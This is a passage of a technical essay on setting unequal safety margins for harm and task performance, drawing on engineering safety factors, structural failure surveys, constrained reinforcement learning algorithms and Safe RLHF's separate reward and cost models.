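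If underestimating harm is 99 times as bad as overestimating it, the developer should act on the 99th percentile of predicted harm. For a normal distribution, this lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a harm prediction with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 should count as about 14.7. For the task, overrating an answer may be about as bad as underrating it, in which case the developer should act on the median, with no pessimism.

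The margin grows slowly with the ratio. A ratio of 9 to 1 requires a margin of 1.28 standard deviations, and a ratio of 999 to 1 requires 3.09. If a developer can't tell whether the ratio is nearer 99 or 999, the margin is uncertain by only about three quarters of a standard deviation. These figures hold only if the distribution is close to normal far from its centre.

The main objection to the first premise is that overestimating harm also hurts people. A refusal may leave a parent without first-aid advice. A company that spends another year testing a tool for finding tumours leaves that year's patients without it. Safety reserves in nature have drawbacks too. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives the example of a tree with a large reserve of strength, which withstands storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller, more delicate trees.

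These losses belong in b, so the formula needs no new term. If the ratio of 99 to 1 left them out, and counting them raises b from 1 to 11, the right value to act on drops from the 99th percentile to the 90th, and the margin drops from 2.33 standard deviations to 1.28. If b equals a, the margin disappears, and if b exceeds a, the developer should assume less harm than the median estimate. The first premise is therefore safe to assume where a mistake could start an epidemic and caution would delay a researcher by an afternoon, but it may be false in emergency medicine. A developer should estimate the ratio for each kind of request, since no single ratio will suit everything people ask a chatbot.

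### How well testers can measure rare harm

Serious harm is rare in any system fit for release, and rare events are hard to measure. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers are good and one in 10,000 is seriously harmful. If testers grade 10,000 random answers, their estimate of the share of good answers will have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. They can expect to find one harmful answer, but have a 37% chance of finding none. Their estimate of the harm rate will have a standard error as large as the rate itself. If they find no harmful answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in 10,000.

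In absolute terms, though, these testers know the harm rate more precisely than the share of good answers, because its standard error is only 0.01 percentage points. Whether the second premise holds depends on how bad a harmful answer is. If one harmful answer matters as much as 1,000 mediocre ones, 0.01 points of uncertainty about harm matters as much as 10 points about quality, which is over thirty times the testers' actual uncertainty about quality. If it matters only as much as ten mediocre answers, the uncertainty about quality matters more and the premise fails.

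Some harms are also easier to judge than quality. Almost anyone can spot an insult, while a lawyer may need an hour to grade a piece of legal advice. The second premise therefore can't justify a large margin against swearing.

In machine learning, the idea that high stakes and poor data go together dates back at least to Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where *risk* means that the probabilities are known and *uncertainty* means that they are unknown or only partly known. He then sorted applications into two types. When a web portal chooses its top news story, mistakes are harmless and the developers can learn from billions of clicks. When a model helps to diagnose patients or sentence defendants, mistakes can ruin lives, the model may make only a few predictions, and its training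 data may not resemble the people it is used on. Minimising the average error, the usual aim in machine learning, is enough for the first type but not the second.

For the second type, Varshney proposed a safety reserve, which limits the worst-case ratio or difference between a model's expected loss and that of the best possible model. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* later repeated this proposal.

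As an invented example, suppose that the best possible diagnostic model would be wrong about 4% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another. Model A is wrong about 5% and 16%, and model B about 7% and 12%. The worst ratio is 1.6 for A and 1.75 for B, so a developer who uses a safety factor picks A. The worst difference is six percentage points for A and three for B, so a developer who uses a safety margin picks B. Choosing between multiplying and adding therefore also means choosing which patients to protect, because A makes fewer errors at the first hospital and B makes fewer at the second.

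Varshney also described a separate factor for one kind of harm, a limit on the ratio of a protected group's risk to everyone else's. Apart from that, the reserve covers the loss as a whole. It is larger for a clinic than for a news portal, but it does not distinguish harm from task performance within a system.

### What a common margin loses

A *common margin* can mean the same percentage on both estimates or the same number of standard deviations. Using the same number of standard deviations addresses the second premise, because the less certain estimate gets the larger adjustment. It does not address the first, because the number of standard deviations each estimate needs depends on how serious an error in it would be. Either premise could therefore justify unequal margins on its own.

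In an invented example, both estimates have normally distributed errors, each measured in its own standard deviations. The loss is 99 per unit for underestimating harm, 1 per unit for overestimating it, and 1 per unit for a task error in either direction. The table gives the average loss under three rules.

| Rule | Margin on harm | Margin on task | Loss from harm errors | Loss from task errors | Total |
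|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margins | 2.33 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.80 | 3.46 |
| Common margin, halfway between | 1.16 | 1.16 | 7.21 | 1.28 | 8.50 |
| Best common margin | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.08 | 4.86 |

With the halfway margin, the true harm exceeds the assumed harm 12% of the time instead of 1%. The best common margin is close to the harm margin, because underestimating harm is by far the most damaging error. It protects almost as well as the separate harm margin, but losses on the task are 2.6 times as high as they need to be, and the total loss is 40% higher.

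Some pessimism about the task doesn't change the system's choice. If a developer subtracts the same amount from the predicted reward of every answer, the answers stay in the same order. Pessimism is wasteful when the deduction varies with uncertainty, so that an unusual but excellent answer loses to a dull one, or when an answer must reach a minimum score before the system may give it.

### Whether a correct calculation needs a margin

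An economist might object that none of this calls for a safety margin. In classical decision theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. If the probabilities and losses are correct, this calculation already gives a rare disaster its full weight. The quantile rule comes from such a calculation, so a developer who finds the 99th percentile and then adds 20% to be safe has counted the same uncertainty twice. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) ask why anyone should give something up to be on the safe side instead of striking the best balance.

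The objection is right about anyone who has the correct numbers. Clausen and Cantwell reply that people usually have only a vague idea of the probabilities, and that they need not use a theory of which action is right as their method for choosing. Their example is the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule combines reaction times, brakes and the value of arriving early into one number, and a driver busy calculating expected values would pay less attention to the road. Toxicologists work similarly when they have only animal data. They take the highest dose that caused no observed harm to the animals, commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and often divide by 10 again to protect the most sensitive humans.

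Some dangers may have no correct probability to find. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the examples of unexpected failures in complex new software and people's responses to safer designs, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts calculate how likely each failure is. They find these assessments useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but say that in most applications uncertainty prevents analysts from finding an objective probability of failure. They conclude that engineers need both methods, because safety factors are indispensable for dangers without a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles that safety engineers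 use into inherently safe design, safety reserves, designs that fail safely and procedural safeguards. They argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of these principles easier to understand.

Even a well-studied quantity can lack a usable probability for extreme values. Hansson notes that test data on materials often can't distinguish a gamma distribution from a lognormal one, two skewed curves that look alike near the middle. For a harm score with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the median is about 9.2 under the gamma curve and 8.9 under the lognormal. But the chance of a score above 40 is about one in 10,700 under the gamma curve and one in 1,300 under the lognormal, eight times as high. A developer could test for years and still not know which curve to use.

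Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved, so it recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the analyst should have included the chance of a mistake. Suppose the analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking, but there is one chance in a thousand that it is badly wrong, and in that case one ship in a thousand sinks. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the two invented numbers about error, for which nobody has data. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately account for the chance that it is itself wrong.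 Both sides may still decide to buy lifeboats, even though they disagree about whether such a guess should be called a probability.

This reply justifies some margin, but justifying an unequal one requires the further claim that the dangers without probabilities lie mostly on the harm side. That is plausible for a chatbot, because bad answers to ordinary questions are common and users complain about them, whereas there is no record of failures for a kind of misuse that has not happened yet.

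A familiar safety factor can also be too weak, and we can tell only from the data. In Clausen and Cantwell's invented example, a substance causes no observed blindness in rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and dividing by 10 gives a supposedly safe human dose of 0.4. A statistical analysis of the same invented studies puts the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33, so 0.4 could still blind someone.

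### Errors with a common cause

The fourth premise may be hard to meet even when a developer has separate reward and cost models and can adjust each model's output by a different amount. If the judges miss an incorrect dose in a fluent answer, the reward model may overrate the answer's quality while the cost model underrates its harm.

Let e_R be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer and e_C the amount by which the cost model underrates its harm, with standard deviations σR and σC. Suppose the developer ranks answers by a single score, the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost, where λ is the weight on harm. The score is then too high by e_R + λe_C, and the variance of that error is

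σR² + λ²σC² + 2λ Cov(e_R, e_C)

The last term contains the *covariance*, which is positive when the two errors tend to be bad together. If σR is 3 and λσC is 4, independent errors give a standard deviation of 5, so a margin of two standard deviations is 10. A correlation of 0.5 adds 12 to the variance and raises the margin to about 12.2. With a correlation of −0.5, which might arise if some judges give high marks on every scale, the errors partly cancel and the margin falls to about 7.2.

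Even with a separate harm limit instead of a single score, the covariance between the two models' errors matters if the developer picks answers by predicted reward. Only the cost model's errors affect whether an answer exceeds the limit, but picking this way favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that the errors are normal, that overrated reward and underrated harm have a correlation of 0.5, and that the reward model overrates a chosen answer by 1.5 standard deviations. The cost model then underrates the answer's harm by an average of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 standard deviations, and the remaining error has a spread of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. To cover 99% of such answers, the developer needs a margin of 0.75 + 2.33 × 0.87, or about 2.8 standard deviations. With a margin of 2.33, the true harm will exceed the assumed harm in 3.4% of them instead of 1%.

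So the developer can still use different margins for the two models but can't choose the harm margin by studying the cost model alone. Structural engineers have the same difficulty with load and strength. The developer can partly measure the correlation between the two models' errors by having specialists regrade a sample of answers for quality and harm, then checking how often both models were wrong together. This won't reveal mistakes that the specialists share with the original judges.

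### Failures outside the list

A larger objection is that safety factors cannot cover problems missing from the engineers' list, and most structural failures seem to start with such problems. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) describes two roofs that failed in the winter of 2003. Two main trusses of a cycling arena in Ballerup, Denmark, fell when there was no snow on the roof, and investigators blamed errors in the structural analysis. Four trusses of an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, fell two weeks after the hall opened, under a quarter of the snow load in the Finnish code. The collapse began at a joint where builders had installed only 7 of the 33 dowels. If a joint's strength is proportional to its number of dowels, this one would have needed a safety factor of about 4.7 to make up for the missing dowels.

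Surveys suggest that such cases are typical. Frühwald and colleagues report a study by Walker in which higher safety factors could not have counteracted 90% of the prime causes of failure. The largest group, at 36% of all causes, was failure to understand the loads or how the structure would really behave. Higher factors could have remedied the other 10%. Deficient materials and workmanship accounted for 4 percentage points of that, and unfavourable variation or combination of loads accounted for none.

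An older survey by Matousek and Schneider covered 800 cases of damage. For 723 of them, it recorded whether those responsible had considered the influence that set off the damage. In 68% of these cases, they had not considered it properly (26% not at all, 26% incorrectly and 16% insufficiently). In another 22%, they had known of the risk and accepted it.

The pattern is similar for timber. Frühwald, in *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, attributes about half of the failures to designers, a quarter to people working on site, and about 11% to wood quality and production. *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018), an analysis of 230 cases, traces most of them to planning errors and finds that heavy snow sometimes triggered a collapse but was rarely its cause. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural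 safety*, report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. They quote an earlier researcher, Allen, who called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

These percentages do not show that factors are useless, because a survey of failures counts only the cases that the existing factors did not prevent. It can't show how many more buildings would have collapsed if engineers had used no factors. Melchers (1995) writes in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability* that significant structural failures are very rare. If load factors work well, almost no building should collapse because of an unusually heavy load alone, so Walker's figure of zero is what one would expect.

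The data have other weaknesses. Frühwald and colleagues warn that the surveys depend on incomplete, voluntary reports, and that the people involved often have a strong interest in hiding the facts. Ren and colleagues object to the label "design error" because investigators tend to stop once they have found one and rarely ask what led to it, such as a budget too small for anyone to check the drawings.

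Engineers also disagree about whether safety factors are meant to cover mistakes. Hansson includes human error in a standard list of five things that safety factors compensate for, alongside heavier loads, weaker materials, imperfect theory and unknown ways of failing. Ren and colleagues agree with EN 1990 that partial factors do not cover human error. A generous margin will absorb a small mistake even if it was not designed to, but it does not make mistakes rarer or smaller. A larger margin on predicted cost would not help a chatbot whose developers had loaded the wrong cost model.

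Engineers therefore do not rely on factors alone. Walker's table describes the gross errors as ones that checking and supervision could reduce. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that reliability analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers also use quality assurance and design for robustness to keep local damage from bringing down the whole structure.

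Hansson's example is the Swedish plan to bury nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. The usual standards of risk assessment do not require all of these barriers, but if a canister fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste. A comparable protection for an AI system would be one that is unaffected by the cost model's mistakes, such as regular review of real answers by people who can withdraw the system. Such review can fail too, and Frühwald and colleagues observe that many control systems in construction do not work as intended.

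## Unequal pessimism in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trying actions and observing the results, so a safety margin also affects which data the system collects. If the system avoids an action because its harm is uncertain, the harm stays uncertain. Many researchers respond by using pessimistic estimates of harm and optimistic estimates of reward.

### The constrained decision problem

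Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formulation, a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. A delivery robot's state might be its position in a hospital. The system receives a reward and a cost, then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state, the action and the step. An *episode* ends after H steps. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is

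maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ C

where C is the limit. The robot might earn a reward for each delivery and incur a cost for each collision.

The learner starts with no information about the probabilities or the average rewards and costs. Researchers judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and by its *violation*, the total cost above the limit. *Soft violation* lets a cautious episode offset a harmful one. If the limit is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 5 and 15, the soft violation after 1,000 episodes is zero. *Hard violation* counts only the excesses, which total 2,500. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites an earlier result that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero. The 2026 paper's own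 guarantees cover only cumulative totals, so a single episode may still exceed the limit.

Hard violation is the better measure for harm to people, because a robot's caution on Tuesday does not undo an injury it caused a patient on Monday. Yu and colleagues go further and require that, with high probability, the expected cost stay within the limit in every episode, including the first. They therefore assume that the developer already has a safe policy and knows its expected cost.

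### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In this invented example, a system must choose one of three actions under a cost limit of 1. The table gives each estimate with its standard deviation, and the bounds lie two standard deviations from the estimate.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Upper bound on cost | Lower bound on reward | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ± 1 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.3 | 8 | 12 |
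| B | 8 ± 2.5 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.05 | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |

With no margin, the system picks A, which has the highest estimated reward and an estimated cost just within the limit. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that A's true cost is above the limit. A system that is pessimistic about both cost and reward rules out A, because A's cost could be 1.3, and picks C, whose lower bound on reward is 4, compared with 3 for B. A system that is pessimistic about cost but optimistic about reward also rules out A, but it picks B, whose reward could be as high as 13. B meets the limit even at its upper bound on cost, so being pessimistic about reward gives up B's likely higher reward and adds very little safety.

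A system that relied on the best estimates of reward, 8 for B and 5 for C, would also choose B. Optimism makes a difference when an uncertain action looks slightly worse. If B's estimated reward were 4 ± 2.5, the system relying on best estimates would keep choosing C and never discover whether B is better. An optimistic system would try B, because B's reward might be 9.

Such a guess may be wrong, but the system can correct it with little loss. Suppose the original estimate of 8 came from a single trial and B's true average is only 4. If further trials average 4, B's upper bound falls below C's after nine of them, and the system has lost about nine units of reward. A system that wrongly stays with C when B is worth 8 loses three units every round for as long as it runs. A wrong guess about harm may injure somebody before the system can correct it.

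This is another reason to treat the two sides unequally, but only while the system is still learning. After training ends, nobody gains from trying B to find out how good it is, so a developer can use pessimistic cost constraints, including those for language models, without optimism about reward.

### Why the reward side gets the larger radius

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, turned this rule into an algorithm with a proof. A *bandit* is a decision problem in which actions earn rewards but do not change the state. In each round, the learner receives a set of actions, each described by d numbers. The average reward and the average cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, and both lie between 0 and 1. The learner does not know the weights. It must keep the expected cost of its policy at or below a limit τ, and it knows one safe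 action whose cost c₀ is below τ. Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate the reward weights and the cost weights from earlier rounds, using a form of least-squares fitting that discourages very large weights.
2. Draw a *confidence set* around each estimate. With a standard radius, these sets contain the true weights in every round with high probability. Multiply the radius by α_r for reward and α_c for cost.
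3. Find the highest cost that each policy could have under any weights in the cost set, and discard the policies for which it exceeds τ. The safe action always remains.
4. Among the remaining policies, choose the one with the highest possible reward under any weights in the reward set.
5. Draw an action from that policy, then observe its reward and cost.

The algorithm uses α_c = 1 and α_r = 1 + 2/(τ − c₀). If the limit τ is 0.5 and the safe action's cost c₀ is 0.1, the reward radius is six times the standard one, which increases optimism about reward.

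The proof that regret stays low in an ordinary bandit fails under pessimism about cost, which may remove the best policy from the options. In an ordinary bandit, the best policy is always an option, so the policy that the learner picks has an optimistic reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The regret in each round is then at most the difference between the chosen policy's optimistic and true rewards, which tends to shrink as data accumulate.

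Pacchiano and colleagues repair the argument by mixing the best policy with the safe action. Suppose that the best policy has reward r and a cost of at most τ, and let w be the standard uncertainty about it. The estimate of its cost may be too high by w, and the margin adds another w, so its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w. Now consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability η and takes the safe action otherwise. Its pessimistic cost is within the limit if

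η = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w)

The mixture is therefore among the learner's options. Its optimistic reward is at least η(r + (α_r − 1)w), where the −1 allows for an estimate that is too low. This is at least r whenever

(τ − c₀)(α_r − 1) ≥ 2r

Since r is at most 1, setting α_r to 1 + 2/(τ − c₀) is always enough.

With τ = 0.5, c₀ = 0.1, r = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the mixture follows the best policy two thirds of the time. With equal radii, its optimistic reward could be as low as 0.53, below the 0.8 that the proof requires. With α_r = 6, the optimistic reward is at least 0.87. The extra optimism about reward makes up for the good policies that pessimism about cost rules out.

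The formula for α_r depends only on the gap between the limit and the safe action's cost. It would give the same value if the harm were a hundred times worse, so a developer can't use it to decide how cautious to be about a particular harm. That value is sufficient for the proof, but a smaller one might work in practice.

Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than d√T/(τ − c₀), ignoring constants and logarithms, so halving the gap doubles the bound. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that some such penalty is unavoidable for a bandit with K separate actions, where no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the larger of √(KT) and 1/(τ − c₀)². In their simulations with four actions, the learner kept to the limit, and its regret rose as they lowered the limit towards the safe action's cost. Their method also handles several limits with a threshold for each, although a developer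 might prefer to share one risk budget among them.

### What a margin costs

When actions change the state, the learner must also allow for errors in predicting where an action leads. A robot's estimate of the cost of a collision may be exact while its estimate of how often a turn leads into a crowded corridor is too low. Yu and colleagues therefore add two allowances to the average observed cost, one for noise in the observations and one for errors in the transition probabilities. The second allowance must be large enough to cover the error, but any excess rules out safe policies.

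An earlier algorithm, DOPE, used an allowance with a coefficient of 2H, because its proof assumed that the value of the next state could be wrong by the maximum for an entire episode. Yu and colleagues instead account for how much the future total varies, which reduces the coefficient to 8√H. The bound on regret falls from order H³ to order H^2.5, a tenfold reduction for episodes of 100 steps, apart from constants and logarithms. The learner still keeps to the limit in every episode with high probability, so part of the regret that appeared to come from caution was due to a loose proof.

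The improvement may not help in small problems. The new coefficient is lower only when H is above 16. The new allowance also has extra terms, one with a constant of 10,000, that become small only with a lot of data. The bound's denominator still contains the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost. OptCMDP, an older algorithm, avoids that factor and has regret of order H², but its hard violation grows at the same rate as its regret.

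Shrinking the margin over time also reduces the reward it sacrifices. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the limit by ε_t in episode t. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, raising the penalty's weight when the policy exceeds the tightened limit and lowering it otherwise. Such methods tend to oscillate between policies that are too risky and too cautious, so Zuo and colleagues add terms that discourage abrupt changes. The algorithm's estimates of the constraint are optimistic, so all the caution comes from the margin.

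Their main inequality shows the trade-off. After an initial period, each episode satisfies

lost reward ≤ learning error + (H/Ξ)ε_t

violation ≤ learning error − ε_t, or zero if this is negative

where Ξ is the amount by which some policy can stay clear of the original limit. (The two learning errors differ slightly.) With five steps per episode and a Ξ of 0.5, each unit of margin takes one unit off the bound on violation and adds ten to the bound on lost reward.

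To keep the total violation nearly constant, the margin must shrink no faster than the learning error. In this algorithm the margin shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Total lost reward grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, compared with √T for some algorithms that allow violations to keep growing. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 versus 1,000 over a million episodes.

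A nearly constant violation can still be large, because the proof allows violations throughout the initial period and its bound on that period's length grows at least as fast as the ninth power of H. In experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. Violations stayed near zero, and their algorithm lost slightly more reward than a rival when the limit was fixed. These results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover such a small margin.

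All these methods limit expected cost, so they can still allow individual harms. In the earlier example, a policy that chooses A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3 has a pessimistic expected cost of exactly 1, although A alone might cost 1.3. If the system may randomise, even pessimism about both reward and cost favours the mixture over C, because the mixture's reward is at least 6.8.

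Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs. Their learner might receive a patient's test results and choose a dose. A known response curve g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at a full dose, and it multiplies the reward, the cost and the noise in both, so larger doses have less predictable effects. The cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

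g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where m is the patient's average cost at a full dose and κ measures the noise. The learner does not know m, so it uses the highest value in a confidence set. One margin therefore covers noise and another covers errors in the estimate.

Suppose m is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. A limit on expected cost permits a full dose, but if the noise is symmetric, half of these patients will exceed the limit. If δ is 1%, the margin for noise is about 0.61 and g can be at most 0.45, so the expected benefit falls by more than half. Some of this loss comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the developer knew the noise was normal with a standard deviation of κ, the margin would shrink from 3.03κ to 2.33κ, and g could rise to 0.52.

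The regret of Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm grows as d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret here compares the algorithm with an ideal policy that obeys the same limit, so it measures only the loss from learning and leaves out the loss from the smaller dose. To measure the loss from the margin itself, a developer would have to compare the best policies under the two kinds of limit.

In their experiments, their algorithm exceeded the cost limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limited only expected cost. They also tested it on NASA battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the truth, so this test doesn't cover nonlinear costs. Their algorithm doesn't need to be given a safe action, because the model assigns zero cost to a zero dose. That is a mistake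 when a patient needs treatment, just as it is a mistake to score every refusal by a chatbot as harmless.

### Optimism about cost during exploration

Pessimism about cost can also keep a learner from collecting the data that would correct that pessimism. In the earlier example, A's true cost may be only 0.7. If the learner never tries A, and other actions provide no information about A's cost, the learner gives up about two units of reward in every round.

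Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, solve this by working outwards from places known to be safe. In one example, a Mars rover must stay where a safety score is at or above a threshold. They assume a limit on how fast the score changes with distance. If the score is at least 10 at one point, the threshold is 6, and the score changes by at most 2 per metre, every point within two metres is safe. The rover enters a new place only if it can also get back, and it explores for safety before it optimises reward. This method suits terrain, where danger changes gradually, better than written medical advice, where one wrong digit can turn a safe dose into a lethal one.

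In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) are instead optimistic about cost while the system explores. They want a final policy whose average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes stays within a limit. During training, a separate exploration policy chooses actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. They calculate the lower bound on cost from how much several trained cost models disagree. The optimism therefore applies to errors in the models, while the limit still accounts for bad luck in the environment.

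McCarthy and colleagues' main example is a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must be at most 5. When the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average but 20 in the worst 5%, so only the long path is acceptable. An existing risk-averse algorithm found the long path in six of ten training runs. The researchers think this algorithm overestimated the long path's cost and so explored too little. Their own algorithm found the long path in all ten runs. With the guard present in 10% of episodes, the existing algorithm found the long path in three runs and theirs found it in eight.

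The results were less clear in a harder navigation task with a cost limit of 10. Averaged over the worst half of episodes, the cost was 9.6 with optimistic exploration and 11.9 without it. Over the worst quarter, it was 12.7 with and 11.4 without, so both algorithms exceeded the limit. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In a simulation of energy use in buildings, the optimistic version earned more reward and stayed within the limit.

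McCarthy and colleagues aim only for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safe exploration. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. With real patients, every optimistic trial of A would exceed the limit if A's true cost were 1.2.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) proposes a compromise that caps the size of each exploratory step. If the remaining room under the limit is 0.1 and expected cost rises by 0.5 per unit of step, the step can be at most 0.2. If there is no room left and the step would raise the cost, the system does not take it. The cap relies on the estimated cost, so it protects less when that estimate is too low.

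### Older designs for separating safety from performance

Control engineers found a different way to treat task goals and harm limits unequally, by using a separate model for each. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) builds on a method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The paper's controller predicts the effects of each plan with two models, a simple linear one with a known bound on its error and one that keeps learning from data. It picks the plan that performs best under the learned model, choosing only from plans that are safe under the simple model for every error within the bound.

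Errors accumulate over a plan, so the margin grows with each step. Suppose a position must stay below 5, each step adds an error of at most 0.1, and the controller's corrections halve any earlier error. The possible error is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2. The planned position must therefore stay below 4.9, 4.85 and 4.825 at those steps. Aswani and colleagues prove that if the controller starts with a safe plan, the system will always stay within its limits, whatever mistakes the learned model makes.

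Aswani and colleagues use the simple model for safety because a learned model can be badly wrong and has a wider worst-case error bound. If the simple model is wrong by at most 0.1 and learning can change its prediction by up to 0.05 in either direction, the learned prediction could be wrong by up to 0.15. Using the learned model for safety would therefore require a larger margin, even if it were usually more accurate.

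*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) applies a similar check to any learned controller. The method tests whether a proposed action leaves a safe route to a known safe region and, if not, changes the action as little as possible. Both designs suit machines when engineers understand the physics well enough to bound the error, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will use a chatbot's answer.

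Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make their agent pessimistic about all reward, with no separate harm constraint. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover a share β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. When a mentor might do much better, the agent may let the mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or a policy that developers know to be safe.

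This pessimism makes the agent avoid causing anything that has never happened before. For any such event, and subject to a condition on how hard the event is to detect, one of the possible worlds matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. Past data can't rule this world out. If β is high enough to include it, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

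(1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of the zero-reward variant relative to it. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, which could make w much larger.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented disasters without anyone having to list or define the harms in advance, as a margin on a cost model requires. But it also avoids unprecedented benefits, and their theorem gives no protection against harms that have already happened. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their exact method is practical only for very simple sets of models.

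Machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed applying this kind of caution to harm alone. For each action an AI system proposes, a monitor would look for the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, and use the probability of harm under that hypothesis as a bound. If the bound is too high, the monitor would reject the action, however large the reward.

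Suppose three hypotheses about a drug combination have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and imply chances of harm of 0.01%, 2% and 90% respectively. The average chance of harm is about 1.1%. If a hypothesis counts as plausible only when its probability is at least 5%, the bound is 2%, but if the cutoff is 0.5%, the bound is 90%. The choice of cutoff therefore sets the size of the margin. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the monitor also needs somebody to define harm.

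## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language model training

In language model training, human judges usually define harm by labeling and comparing answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Standard RLHF uses only one reward, so a judge who reads a thorough answer to a dangerous question must weigh its quality against its harm in a single judgment.

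### Safe RLHF and the average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness instead of one overall preference. Judges marked each answer as safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers on each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

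The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings. If two answers have costs C₁ and C₂, the cost model's probability that a judge finds the first more harmful is

1/(1 + e^(C₂ − C₁))

The predicted rankings depend only on the differences between costs, so adding 100 to every cost would not change them. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to score above zero and harmless ones below.

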